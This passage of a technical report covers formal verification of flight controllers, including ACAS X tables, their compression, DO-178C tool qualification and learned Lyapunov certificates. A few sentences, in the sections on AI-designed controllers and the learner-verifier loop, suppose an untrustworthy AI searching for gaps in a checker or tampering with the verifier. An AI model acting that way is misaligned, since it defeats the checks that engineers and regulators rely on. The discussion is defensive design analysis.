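Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed the straight-line assumption. They modeled the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The intruder can change its vertical speed or, in another version, its direction, and may do so in the most harmful way possible. They proved that from certain starting states the equipped aircraft always has a maneuver that prevents a near mid-air collision. They had to limit how hard the intruder can accelerate, since no strategy can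 guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The theorem establishes that a safe response exists, but showing that the ACAS X table would produce it would require another comparison with the table.

### Smaller copies of the table

Unmanned aircraft have little memory to spare, and the tables for ACAS Xu are large. The horizontal logic has five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). For comparison, a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*).

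An early solution was to train neural networks to imitate the tables. Researchers used 45 small networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the nine that replace one table need only about half a megabyte. These networks became a standard test for methods that prove properties of neural networks. A property might be, for example, that the network always orders a climb when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties on some of the networks, but its computing time grew exponentially with network size, so it suited only small networks and limited questions.

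Boniol and colleagues later compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables gave no advisory, but in only 57% to 70% of states where the tables called for a turn. Part of the gap may come from differences between versions of the tables, since the networks date from an early stage of ACAS Xu. Even so, proving selected properties of a network evidently doesn't guarantee that it reproduces the tables accurately, especially in states where a collision is possible.

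The researchers also checked the operational tables themselves against the ten properties, which experts had written for the tables' imitations. Four of the properties failed on at least one table. It is unclear whether the tables are wrong in these cases or the properties require something that a good policy shouldn't always do.

Boniol and colleagues copy each table exactly using a binary decision diagram, which finds the right advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. The diagram merges branches that would continue identically. Neighboring states usually have the same advisory, so many branches merge, and each table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. They generated about 1.5 million lines of C code from the diagrams and checked it against every table entry. On a desktop computer, finding an advisory took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 123 microseconds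 for the original table.

The diagrams also make properties easy to check. A program combines the diagram of the policy with a diagram of the states in which the property would fail. If no states remain, the property holds for the whole table. Otherwise, the remaining states are counterexamples. However, the diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores of the others. ACAS Xu needs those scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders, so for now the compressed version handles only one.

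Christensen and colleagues keep the neural network but add a safety net, a small table of every grid point at which the network gives the wrong answer. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if the state isn't listed. In their best designs, the network alone was right for at least 97% of the data. Together, the network and safety net shrank the original tables by a factor of nearly a thousand for horizontal advisories and more than ten for vertical ones. However, they used simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, and the full systems can have up to 10,000 times as many states, so it isn't yet known whether a safety net for the real tables would fit on an aircraft.

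Both methods guarantee agreement only at the grid points. Boniol and colleagues round each measured state to the nearest grid point. Katz and colleagues describe a system that interpolates between grid points, so a copy that matches the table at every grid point could still give different advice between them. A perfect copy would also reproduce any mistakes in the table. If the table had been compressed before the fix, the aircraft in the earlier example would still have leveled off into the intruder's path.

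### Optimized, simulated and proved

In ACAS X, optimization produced the table, and simulation supplied most of the evidence for its safety, with flight tests to check the simulator. The proofs establish only which advisories are safe in an idealized encounter and whether compressed versions of the table match the original. None of them covers the whole system in flight, with interpolated table values, uncertain tracking and a human pilot.

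Regulators approved ACAS X even though a program had computed its policy and nobody could read that policy as a set of rules. They relied on simulations, flight tests and later monitoring, without a certificate for the finished policy. ACAS X is therefore a strong precedent for putting a computed policy into service, but a much weaker one for trusting a policy because of a proof. It doesn't show that regulators would accept an AI company's controller that came with a certificate but little test data.

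## Why do aviation regulators accept control code written by a program?

ACAS X is unusual because a program chose its policy. Engineers usually design the controller themselves and use a program only to write its code. Regulators have approved such software for many aircraft, mostly without a proof that the program translates the design into code correctly. They rely on qualification, a documented examination of the program that can take as much work as approving the flight software itself.

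### From a diagram to flight code

Control engineers usually draw a controller as a diagram in which signals pass through boxes that add, multiply, delay or limit them. Programmers traditionally translated the diagram by hand into a language such as C. They often knew little about the aircraft, so an ambiguous diagram could easily lead to wrong code.

SCADE is a commercial design tool that gives every diagram one exact meaning. *Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, traces SCADE's language to Lustre, an academic language for programs that run in repeated cycles. The toy controller would need one box that multiplies the measurement by -0.7 and another that limits the result to between -1 and 1. SCADE's code generator, KCG, turns the diagram into C. If the diagram breaks the language's rules, for instance because two boxes each wait for the other's output, KCG produces no code. The generated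 C has no recursion, unbounded loops or memory allocation during operation, which makes it easier to analyze.

Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), a handbook from the tool's maker, lists Airbus flight controls and Pratt & Whitney engine controls among SCADE's uses. According to Electronic Specifier's *Esterel Technologies Expands Certification Coverage with SCADE*, a company announcement from about 2008, American, European and Canadian regulators had by then accepted KCG on more than 25 aircraft programs. The next version was due for qualification on several more, including the Airbus A400M military transport. Airbus Helicopters used a competing tool, Simulink, to generate certified flight software for its EC130 from diagrams. MathWorks' *Airbus Helicopters Accelerates Development of DO-178B Certified Software with Model-Based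 Design* credits the method with cutting software testing time by two-thirds, though MathWorks sells Simulink and the figure may overstate the benefit.

### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C is the industry standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion for software tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the regulations. EASA, the European regulator, has harmonized its guidance with the FAA's. DO-178C's requirements are stricter when a failure would be worse, ranging from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level D, where it would be minor.

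A company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to skip, reduce or automate work that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output. The company can use an unqualified code generator, but then people must check the generated C code as if a programmer had written it. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
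|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the flight software, and so could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and the company also uses the result to drop other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

KCG is qualified at TQL-1. Thales, a French avionics company, qualified its own code generator for level B software at TQL-2, according to Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017).

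Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the developer of a code generator must write down every translation rule, review the rules, and test the generator against them. The requirements must describe all the generator's functions, including any that users didn't ask for, and specify how it responds to failures so that it doesn't emit wrong code. The company building the aircraft software then tests the generator on its own computers. For KCG, Ansys gives the authorities documents that include a qualification plan, a definition of the language, and a summary that lists unresolved defects. The authorities can audit the rest at Ansys. Each approval covers one project, so the next project has to apply again, though it can reuse much of the evidence.

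### What qualification replaces

In return, the company can skip most of the review of the generated C. Reviewers would otherwise have to check that the code implements the detailed design, follows the planned architecture, obeys the coding standard, traces back to the design, and is verifiable, accurate and consistent. The saving can be large, since Ansys estimates that verification takes up to 80% of the development budget for such software.

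Qualification is meant to ensure, in Pothon's words, that "What is in the model is in the code". It doesn't show that the design is good. If an engineer draws +0.7 where the toy controller needs -0.7, KCG will correctly produce C that pushes the plant the wrong way. People therefore still compare the diagram with the requirements, usually by review and simulation. They also have to check running time, memory use and overflow, and test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer.

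At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision affects the outcome by itself, which for "A or (B and C)" takes four tests out of eight possible combinations. For code from KCG, engineers can measure this coverage on the diagram, using another qualified tool.

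Measuring code coverage could catch the flawed toy controller that passed 99 test runs, provided that its code handles the bad strip in a separate branch. No test run enters the strip, so the coverage report would list that branch as never executed. An engineer would look for a requirement that explains the branch, find none, and delete it. In a neural network or a lookup table, however, the same few lines of arithmetic handle every state, so tests can execute every line and still miss the bad strip.

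### Qualifying, proving or checking

Qualification bases trust in a generator on how people developed and tested it. A correctness proof is stronger, because it covers every program the generator could be given. The best-known generator with such a proof is CompCert, which translates C into machine code. *Closing the Gap* (Schommer, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the first commercially available optimizing compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves exactly as the C program specifies.

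The proof can also make software faster. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, several of them Airbus engineers, evaluated CompCert for level A flight control software in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (2012). The existing process compiled without optimization to keep the machine code in predictable patterns. With CompCert, engineers could rely on the proof instead and let the compiler optimize.

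Vélus, a research compiler for Lustre, extends CompCert's proof to cover the translation from Lustre to C. It translates Lustre's equations into a form of C that CompCert accepts, with a proof that the resulting machine code computes what the equations describe. For a small diagram-like program, this covers both the step that KCG handles by qualification and the compilation that follows. However, Vélus accepts a simpler language than SCADE.

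Another option is to check each output instead of examining the generator. In translation validation, a separate program compares the generated code with the source and accepts it only if it can show that the two behave alike. For the toy controller, it would have to show that the code and the diagram give the same push for every x. A generator bug that only affects other diagrams doesn't affect this controller. CompCert uses this approach when it assigns values to the processor's registers. An unproved program searches for a good assignment, and a proved checker accepts or rejects it. A controller's certificate applies the same idea to design, since a trusted program checks what an untrusted search produces.

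A translation validator may reject correct code because it can't find an argument that the code is correct, and engineers then have no code to use until they work out why. But it can check the output of any version of the generator, whereas a new version of KCG or CompCert needs fresh evidence about the tool. This matters for code written by AI models, because companies replace the models every few months.

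### From real numbers to running code

Even a perfect translation may not preserve a safety proof, because the proof often describes an idealized controller. The toy controller's proof assumes that the controller measures x exactly, computes with real numbers and acts immediately, none of which an actual controller does.

Suppose the sensor rounds x to the nearest 0.1. At x = 0.04 it reads zero, so the controller doesn't push and x grows to 0.048. The certificate required the absolute value of x to fall at every step, so it fails. The weaker claim that x ends up within 0.07 of zero and stays there still holds, because rounding changes the measurement by at most 0.05 and the push by at most 0.035. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic has the same kind of effect, but it is usually far smaller.

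Overflow can be much worse. A cheap 16-bit processor might store x in thousandths and compute 0.7x by multiplying by 7 and then dividing by 10. At x = 4.7 the product is 32,900, but the largest number the processor can store is 32,767. On typical hardware, the result wraps around to -32,636. The controller then computes 0.7x as about -3.26 and pushes the wrong way, with u = 1. The plant jumps to 6.64 and is beyond recovery. Although the formula is right, the code fails for every x above 4.681.

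Timing can also invalidate a proof. If the computer acts every second on a current measurement, the rule u = -1.2x brings a small deviation x to zero in one second. If it acts only every two seconds and holds each push in between, x reaches zero after one second but is -1.2 times its starting value after two, so the deviation grows by 20% each time the computer acts. If it acts every second on a measurement that is one second old, small deviations swing back and forth and grow by about 10% a second. The gentler rule u = -0.7x still shrinks small deviations in both cases, although with the delay they shrink by only about 16% a second on average instead of 50%.

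Engineers can close the gap by putting these errors into the world model. The verifier must then prove the claim for every measurement error up to a stated bound, with the delay included. This usually shrinks the verified envelope. In the toy plant, if no push arrives in the first second, any run that starts above about 4.17 passes 5 before the controller can respond. The proof must also cover the time between measurements, since an oscillating plant could leave the safe region and return before the next reading.

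The engineers then have to show that the real computer stays within the bounds. They check that no calculation can overflow and estimate the longest time a cycle can take. To test the compiler, Ansys supplies sample programs that cover the kinds of C code KCG generates. Engineers compile them, run them on the aircraft's computer and check that the results match the expected ones, allowing for small rounding differences. CompCert's proof is stronger evidence that the compilation is correct, but it can't remove the rounding, because the C program itself rounds.

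### Could an AI take the generator's place?

KCG does a narrow job. It generates the same code from the same diagram, and its developers can list the rules it follows. A frontier model that designs controllers may give a different answer each time, and no rule determines which answer is right. Its developer would also have to describe all its functions, including those users didn't ask for, which seems hopeless for a general-purpose model. Qualifying such a model at TQL-1 is therefore unrealistic.

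DO-178C's test for qualifying tools suggests that an AI that designs a controller needs no qualification if people verify everything it produces. The AI does the control engineer's job, and the standard relies on checking the engineer's design. For example, an AI could draw the toy controller in SCADE, people could review and simulate the diagram, and KCG could translate it into code. The controller's requirements would have to come from elsewhere, because the standard's supplement on models demands requirements separate from the model, which here is the diagram.

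A certificate is attractive because a program could do much of this review. A checking tool needs only TQL-5 if it replaces a single check, even at level A. If the company also uses the certificate to drop some of its testing, the tool needs TQL-4, which is still much less demanding than TQL-1. So the company can check the AI's output instead of qualifying the AI, but it then has to qualify the checker, at a lower level.

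However, Pothon lists conditions an applicant has to consider when a qualified tool checks an unqualified one's output. The checker must cover all the verification objectives that apply to the output. A Lyapunov certificate covers stability in the world model, but it doesn't show that the code follows a coding standard or fits in memory. The checker must also be set up correctly, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with it. No single mistake should affect both tools, which is a reason not to let the same AI write the checker. Using separate teams or different technical approaches reduces the risk of a shared mistake.

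TQL-5 may also be too lenient for this purpose. Its drafters wanted it to be about as demanding as the older rule for checking tools, under which a tool had to meet its requirements in normal operation. An AI that submits thousands of candidate controllers is likely to find gaps in the checker by accident, and an untrustworthy one might look for them. A small, formally verified proof checker, as ARIA's thesis proposed, would therefore be better than an ordinary tool with TQL-5 approval.

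Regulators might still want tests. According to Pothon, one of DO-178C's main principles is to use several verification filters, so that one can catch what another misses. An applicant can remove a filter but has to justify it. The FAA recognizes a supplement on formal methods, so a company can offer proofs as evidence within the existing system.

### Rules for machine-learned components

A neural network fits this system less well than a diagram does. DO-178C calls for engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. In a trained network, the code only multiplies and adds, and the behavior comes from weights that a training program computed. Engineers can verify the arithmetic but can't trace a particular weight to a requirement. ACAS X's table entries have the same problem, but regulators accepted them after years of simulation and flight tests.

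Aviation companies want machine learning mainly for tasks that conventional engineering handles badly. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility and prediction of the best flight path. In 2021, the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE jointly published a statement of concerns. They concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would need new means of compliance, as Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

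A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been drafting a standard for machine-learned systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Slides from August 2025 gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of the end of December 2026. After publication, regulators would still have to recognize the standard, which took the FAA about a year and a half for DO-178C.

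The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. A frozen, verified controller is the first kind, which is the easier case. EASA's provisional guidance from the same year covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The controller could still be a hard case for EASA, because a network that moves an aircraft's control surfaces acts without waiting for a person.

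## How can a controller and the proof of its safety be found together?

The toy controller's certificate was easy to guess because the plant has only one variable. Designing a certificate by hand for a larger plant takes a good deal of intuition and luck, according to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), so researchers have automated the search. A program trains a controller and a certificate together, and a verifier looks for states where the pair breaks the certificate's conditions.

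### Conditions that hold for all time

Let f(x) be the state one step after x, with the controller's action included. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number. It must meet three conditions in a region around the target, which is at 0:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every other x

In words, V is lowest at the target and decreases at every step. If the plant changes continuously instead of in steps, the last condition becomes dV/dt < 0.

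These conditions cover at most one step at a time, but they guarantee long-run convergence. If the toy controller starts at x = 4.9, then V = x² starts at 24.01. While V is at least 1, each step lowers it by at least 0.195, so V must drop below 1 within 120 steps. The same argument works for any positive level, such as 0.01, though lower levels have a smaller minimum drop and take more steps. V and x therefore both approach zero.

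The argument fails if the plant leaves the region where the conditions hold. Suppose a plant has two variables, and the verifier has checked V = x² + 10y² wherever both lie between -1 and 1. A step from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.2, 0.7) lowers V from 8.91 to 6.34 but takes the plant out of the checked square, and the next step could raise V again. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) therefore requires every permitted starting state to lie in a level set that fits inside the checked region. A level set contains all the states where V is at most some number. In this example, the largest one that fits is V ≤ 1. A plant that starts there can't leave, because leaving would raise V above 1.

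A barrier certificate B proves only that the plant never enters an unsafe set. For a plant that moves in steps, it must meet these conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted start

B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0

B isn't positive at the start, and no step can make it positive, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the toy plant starts within 4 of zero and anything beyond 5 is unsafe. Then B = x² - 24.01 works, because any state within 4.9 of zero is followed by one within 4.88 of zero. The rule u = -0.2x would also pass, because it leaves x where it is. But it never brings the plant to its target, so it has no Lyapunov function.

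For continuous plants, Edwards and colleagues check the last condition only on the border, where B = 0. It is enough that B is falling there, because a continuous path can't leave the region without crossing its border. But a plant that moves in steps can jump over the border. The flawed toy controller pushes correctly at 4.9, so a check of the border alone would accept it, but from 4.215 it sends the plant straight to 6.06.

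### Certificates for random disturbances

Now suppose that gusts hit the toy plant. In 1% of seconds a gust adds 2 to x, and in another 1% it subtracts 2. No controller can make V fall at every step, because a gust can always push the plant away from its target. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use a certificate that has to fall only on average. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that, with probability at least p, the plant reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set. The conditions are:

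V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere

V(x) ≤ 1 at every permitted start

V(x) ≥ 1/(1 - p) at every unsafe state

V falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step, wherever x is outside the target set and V(x) ≤ 1/(1 - p)

For p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 in every unsafe state. V behaves like a gambler's money in a game that never favours the gambler. A gambler who starts with £1 can reach £10 with probability at most 1/10, since a higher chance would put their average holding above £1. Because V can't go below zero, its fixed average fall can't continue forever, and the game must end. So almost surely, either the plant reaches the target set or V climbs to 10. The probability that V climbs to 10 is at most 10%, so the plant reaches the target set first with a probability of at least 90%.

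For the gusty toy plant, let the permitted starts be within 1.5 of zero, the target set within 0.5, and the unsafe states at least 4.75 away. V = x²/2.25 then meets all the conditions for p = 0.9. The gusts add 0.08 to the average of x² after each step, which makes x² rise on average only when x is near zero. At x = 0.2, x² is 0.04 and its average after the next step is 0.09, so the target has to be a set rather than a single point.

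The 90% figure is very pessimistic here. It takes at least three gusts to drive the plant from 1.5 into the unsafe set, and the true risk is well under one in a thousand. This certificate also can never prove that the plant is certain to avoid an unsafe set, because at p = 1 the required level 1/(1 - p) is infinite. On three simulated tasks, the highest probabilities that Žikelić and colleagues verified were between 90.4% and 93.3%. A follow-up, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), applies the same reasoning to policies built from several parts.

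### Running the loop on the toy plant

The search is a learner-verifier loop. The learner draws sample states and trains the controller and certificate to meet the conditions at those states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate fails. For a Lyapunov function, one choice is the average over the samples of

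max(0, V(f(x)) - V(x) + m)

This is zero if V falls by at least the margin m at every sample.

To keep the toy example simple, we fix the certificate as V = x², and the learner chooses only the gain k in u = -kx, with u capped at the actuator's limits. The operators want a proof for every x from -6 to 6.

The first candidate has k = 0.1. The verifier returns x = 1, which goes to 1.1, so V rises from 1 to 1.21. The learner adds x = 1 to its samples. With a margin of 0.75, the loss there is 0.96 and falls to zero as k increases to 0.7.

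The verifier checks k = 0.7 and returns x = 5.5, which goes to 5.6, so V rises from 30.25 to 31.36. The learner adds this state too, but now training can't help, because the controller already pushes as hard as the actuator allows at 5.5 and a larger gain has no effect there.

An engineer therefore narrows the claim to x up to 4.9. This time the verifier proves that V falls at every state in the region except the target. The region is also a level set of V, so the plant stays inside it, and the loop ends with a verified controller.

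This guarantee holds even if the learner makes mistakes or is hostile, because the verifier covers every state. A training loss of zero, by contrast, shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues point out in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) that the learner and verifier are independent, so an engineer could replace the usual training program with a language model and keep the same verifier. But the learner must not be able to change the plant model, the claimed region or the verifier.

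### From the first learned pairs to Fossil

The loop comes from software research, where it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to complete partly written programs. Control researchers later used it to find polynomial certificates.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first presented in 2019) was the first paper to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, according to Dawson and colleagues. Chang's team started each controller from a standard design for a linear approximation of the plant, because training from a random start rarely led to a good controller. On four simulated plants, including a pendulum balanced upright and a hovering aircraft, they report regions of guaranteed recovery 300% to 600% larger than the standard design's. For the aircraft and the balancing robots, they slightly relaxed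 the Lyapunov conditions to avoid numerical trouble in the solver, so the proofs for those plants are weaker than the definition requires.

Chang and colleagues also left a small ball around the target unchecked, so they proved that the plant gets close to its target but not that it settles there. Abate and colleagues removed this limitation in 2020 for plants whose controller was already fixed. They built V from units that square their inputs, which makes V a polynomial that a solver can handle exactly. In their two-variable example, the verifier rejected two candidates for V and accepted the third. They also added 20 random states near each counterexample, because without them the learner tended to fix one point at a time and the verifier kept finding new counterexamples close by.

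Žikelić and colleagues tested whether it helps to train the controller and certificate together. They first searched for certificates for three briefly trained controllers, keeping the controllers frozen, and all three searches failed. When the search could also adjust the controllers, it succeeded on two of the three tasks, with verified probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%. It isn't clear whether the frozen controllers were unsafe or just hard to certify, but the joint search could deal with either problem.

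Abate's group at Oxford turned these methods into a software tool, Fossil. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added the ability to search for a controller and its certificate together. The user supplies the plant's equations, the region, the type of certificate and the size of the networks. Fossil can prove seven kinds of property, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe set and then staying near the goal.

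In Fossil's programming interface, the user writes the plant's equations twice, once for the learner and once for the verifier. If the verifier's copy is wrong, Fossil can produce a valid proof about the wrong plant, whereas a mistake in the learner's copy only produces poor candidates.

Many control engineers instead look for a control Lyapunov function, which proves that a suitable action exists in every state. The controller then typically has to find that action by solving an optimization problem while the plant runs. Fossil produces an explicit controller, so no search is needed during operation.

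### How the verifiers work

Fossil and the systems of 2019 and 2020 use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. The loop gives the solver the negation of the desired claim. For the toy plant, the negation is that some nonzero x within 4.9 of zero has V(f(x)) ≥ V(x). Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that there are no solutions verifies the certificate.

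The solver Z3 gives exact answers for polynomials. dReal can also handle functions such as sines, but only to within a small tolerance. Its result is reliable when it reports no counterexample, but a counterexample it does report may only nearly break the condition. A false counterexample wastes some training but can't cause a bad controller to be accepted. Chang and colleagues also left out a ball around the target because of this tolerance. At x = 0.001, the toy plant's V falls by only 0.00000075, which a solver with such a tolerance can't distinguish from zero.

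SMT solving typically takes exponentially longer as the network grows, and larger regions also make it harder. Abate and colleagues tried five networks with two hidden layers on the same plant, and all of them succeeded for a region of radius 50 but timed out at radius 200.

Sum-of-squares methods use the fact that an expression such as (x - y)² + y² is never negative. If a program can write the fall in V as a sum of squares, V never rises. Near the toy plant's target, the fall is x² - (0.5x)² = 0.75x², which is already a square. Farther out, it is x² - (1.2x - 1)², which becomes negative beyond 5, so the proof there must also use the limits of the region. These methods can find a certificate as well as check one, and for a fixed controller the search is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

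The search is no longer convex when both the controller and the certificate are unknown, which is one reason researchers turned to neural networks. Sum-of-squares methods also require the plant's equations to be polynomial, and the computation they need grows steeply with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials. Their certificates need a further check because the methods compute with rounded numbers. When Abate and colleagues gave such certificates to the solver Z3, it timed out on two of four plants.

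Mixed-integer programming suits plants and networks made of straight-line pieces. The toy controller has three pieces: full push one way, -0.7x, and full push the other way. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, so each unit adds a choice between two pieces. The program represents each choice by an on-off variable, and solving it gives the largest possible rise in the certificate over one step. For the toy plant, the certificate would be the absolute value of x, since x² isn't made of straight lines. Ten ReLU units allow up to 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow up to about a billion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the solving time still tends to grow exponentially with the number of units.

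Bound propagation divides the region into cells and calculates limits on V for each cell as a whole. In the toy plant's cell from x = 2 to x = 3, V is at least 4 before the step. The next state is between 1.4 and 2.6, so V is at most 6.76 afterward. These limits don't exclude a rise, although V falls everywhere in the cell. They are loose because the lowest V before the step and the highest V after it come from different values of x. The verifier therefore branches, splitting the cell and checking each part. The two halves are still too wide, but all four quarters pass.

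Cells must be much smaller where V barely falls, and near x = 4.9 they must be narrower than about 0.017. The number of cells multiplies with each variable, so at 100 cells per variable, a plant with six variables needs a trillion cells. Splitting only the inconclusive cells keeps the number down. Žikelić and colleagues also train their networks so that the outputs change slowly as the state changes, which lets the verifier use a coarser grid.

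Whether learning or checking takes longer varies from system to system. On Chang and colleagues' pendulum, learning took about 40 times as long as checking. In Fossil, the verifier usually takes most of the time. One Fossil problem with three variables took between 1.3 and 312 seconds, depending on the random start, and learning never took more than 0.04 seconds of that.

### When the search finds nothing

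The loop may never end. If the operators of the toy plant had insisted on a proof up to 6, the learner could have tried new gains forever and every one would have failed at 5.5. The loop can also run forever when a solution exists. A badly designed learner might move k halfway towards 0.2 each time, trying 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on. All of these fail, and the learner never reaches 0.7, which would pass. Fossil therefore stops after 25 or 100 rounds, depending on the property. Žikelić and colleagues' program stops after a time limit and returns "Unknown".

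A failed search doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. On its hardest published problem, a safety proof for a plant with eight variables, Fossil found a certificate in seven of ten runs that differed only in their random starting values. In the other three, it failed to find a certificate even though one existed.

Even a genuine counterexample may reveal a fault only in the certificate. Suppose the toy controller has k = 1.9, and the learner proposes a lopsided V that equals x² for positive x and 10x² for negative x. From x = 0.5 the plant goes to -0.35, so V rises from 0.25 to 1.225 and the verifier rejects the pair. But the controller works, because x then goes to 0.245, then to about -0.17, and settles at zero. An engineer can check whether the controller is also at fault by simulating the plant from the counterexample. With k = 0.7, for example, a simulation starting at x = 5.5 runs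 away, so that controller is at fault.

Sometimes no certificate of the chosen type exists. The plant in Abate and colleagues' worked example settles from every starting point, yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole plane. They found one only because they limited the region to a circle. Neural networks are more flexible. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that for any plant that settles at its target, some neural network can serve as the certificate, except in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the target. But that network may be too large to train or verify, so the loop can still fail.

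Abate (2025) generalizes the method in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. A neural proof consists of a proof rule, such as the Lyapunov conditions, and a trained network that satisfies it. Most of the rules establish only that if a certificate exists, the property holds. Researchers have studied the converse much less, especially for random systems. Where the converse also holds, proving that no certificate exists would show that the property fails, but failing to find one would not.

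Abate sees an acute need for methods that scale to larger plants. He cites, as one way forward, work by Rickard and colleagues that replaces the SMT solver with a statistical guarantee calculated from the training samples. This substitution is roughly a step down from V9 to V8 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. It makes larger plants easier to handle but gives up a full proof's protection against flaws hidden by an untrusted learner.

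## How large are the control systems verified this way so far?

The largest plant with a formally certified neural controller in recent work has ten state variables, and the most complete stability proofs cover plants with up to about eight. A state variable is one of the numbers that describe a plant at a given moment. The toy plant has one, and a pendulum has two, its angle and its speed. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six, which are its two coordinates, its tilt, and the rate of change of each. Researchers obtained all these results in simulation.

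### From pendulums to drones

Later work is measured against *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). In it, Yang, Dai and colleagues trained a controller and a Lyapunov function for the planar drone, then confirmed the pair in 1.1 hours with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses bound propagation and branching. They say earlier neural methods with full proofs had handled systems with two variables, or four for a cart balancing a pole. They also cite reported errors in Chang and colleagues' results for systems with more than two variables.

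Another team had claimed a proof for a six-variable aircraft in 2023. Yang and colleagues found that the team's program skipped every state in which any one variable was close to zero, when it should have skipped only those in which all six were. The proof therefore left out about 47% of the region by volume, an error the verifier could not detect. After the team corrected the program, training no longer succeeded on that aircraft.

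Yang and colleagues also verified a drone that doesn't measure its own state. It receives six distances from a simulated lidar (a laser range sensor), and a second network estimates the height, tilt and speeds from them. The estimates can be wrong, so the proof treats each estimation error as another variable, for eight variables in all. The proof took 8.9 hours and covers only small deviations.

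Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) sought larger envelopes in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. For the cart and pole, they certified an envelope with 330 times the volume of the best earlier one, after 21 hours of verification. Verifying the planar drone took 58 hours, and the result is much weaker than Yang and colleagues' proof. It shows that the drone never leaves a certain set, but not that it settles at its target. Verification is difficult partly because Li and colleagues' plants change continuously instead of in steps, so the verifier must bound the slope of the Lyapunov function multiplied by the plant's velocity, and its bounds on products are loose.

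They also trained a controller for a 12-variable drone that flies in three dimensions, but couldn't verify it. More than a million simulated flights all reached the target, but a longer search often found states that broke the certificate's conditions.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) verifies a controller for only eight seconds of drone flight. The drone is modeled with six variables and has to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. The proof covers the flight only until the drone reaches that goal.

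The arm in Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues' *Hyperlyve* (2026) has only four variables, but its controller has four layers of 64 units, compared with two layers of eight for Yang and colleagues' drone. Hyperlyve's certificate is a network of ReLU units, so it consists of flat pieces. The program lists all the pieces and checks each one separately. The slope is constant within a piece, which removes most of the difficulty of handling products. The whole search took 53 minutes. Checking a finished certificate took under two and a half minutes, while α,β-CROWN failed to finish the same check in an hour. Hyperlyve can't design controllers yet, so the researchers gave it an already trained one.

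Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) report the ten-variable result in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. They trained a drone's controller and certificate together in under 11 minutes on a desktop computer. The certificate shows that the gap between any two flights shrinks by about 10% a second, as measured by a distance function that the program also learns. A drone that starts away from its planned route therefore converges to it.

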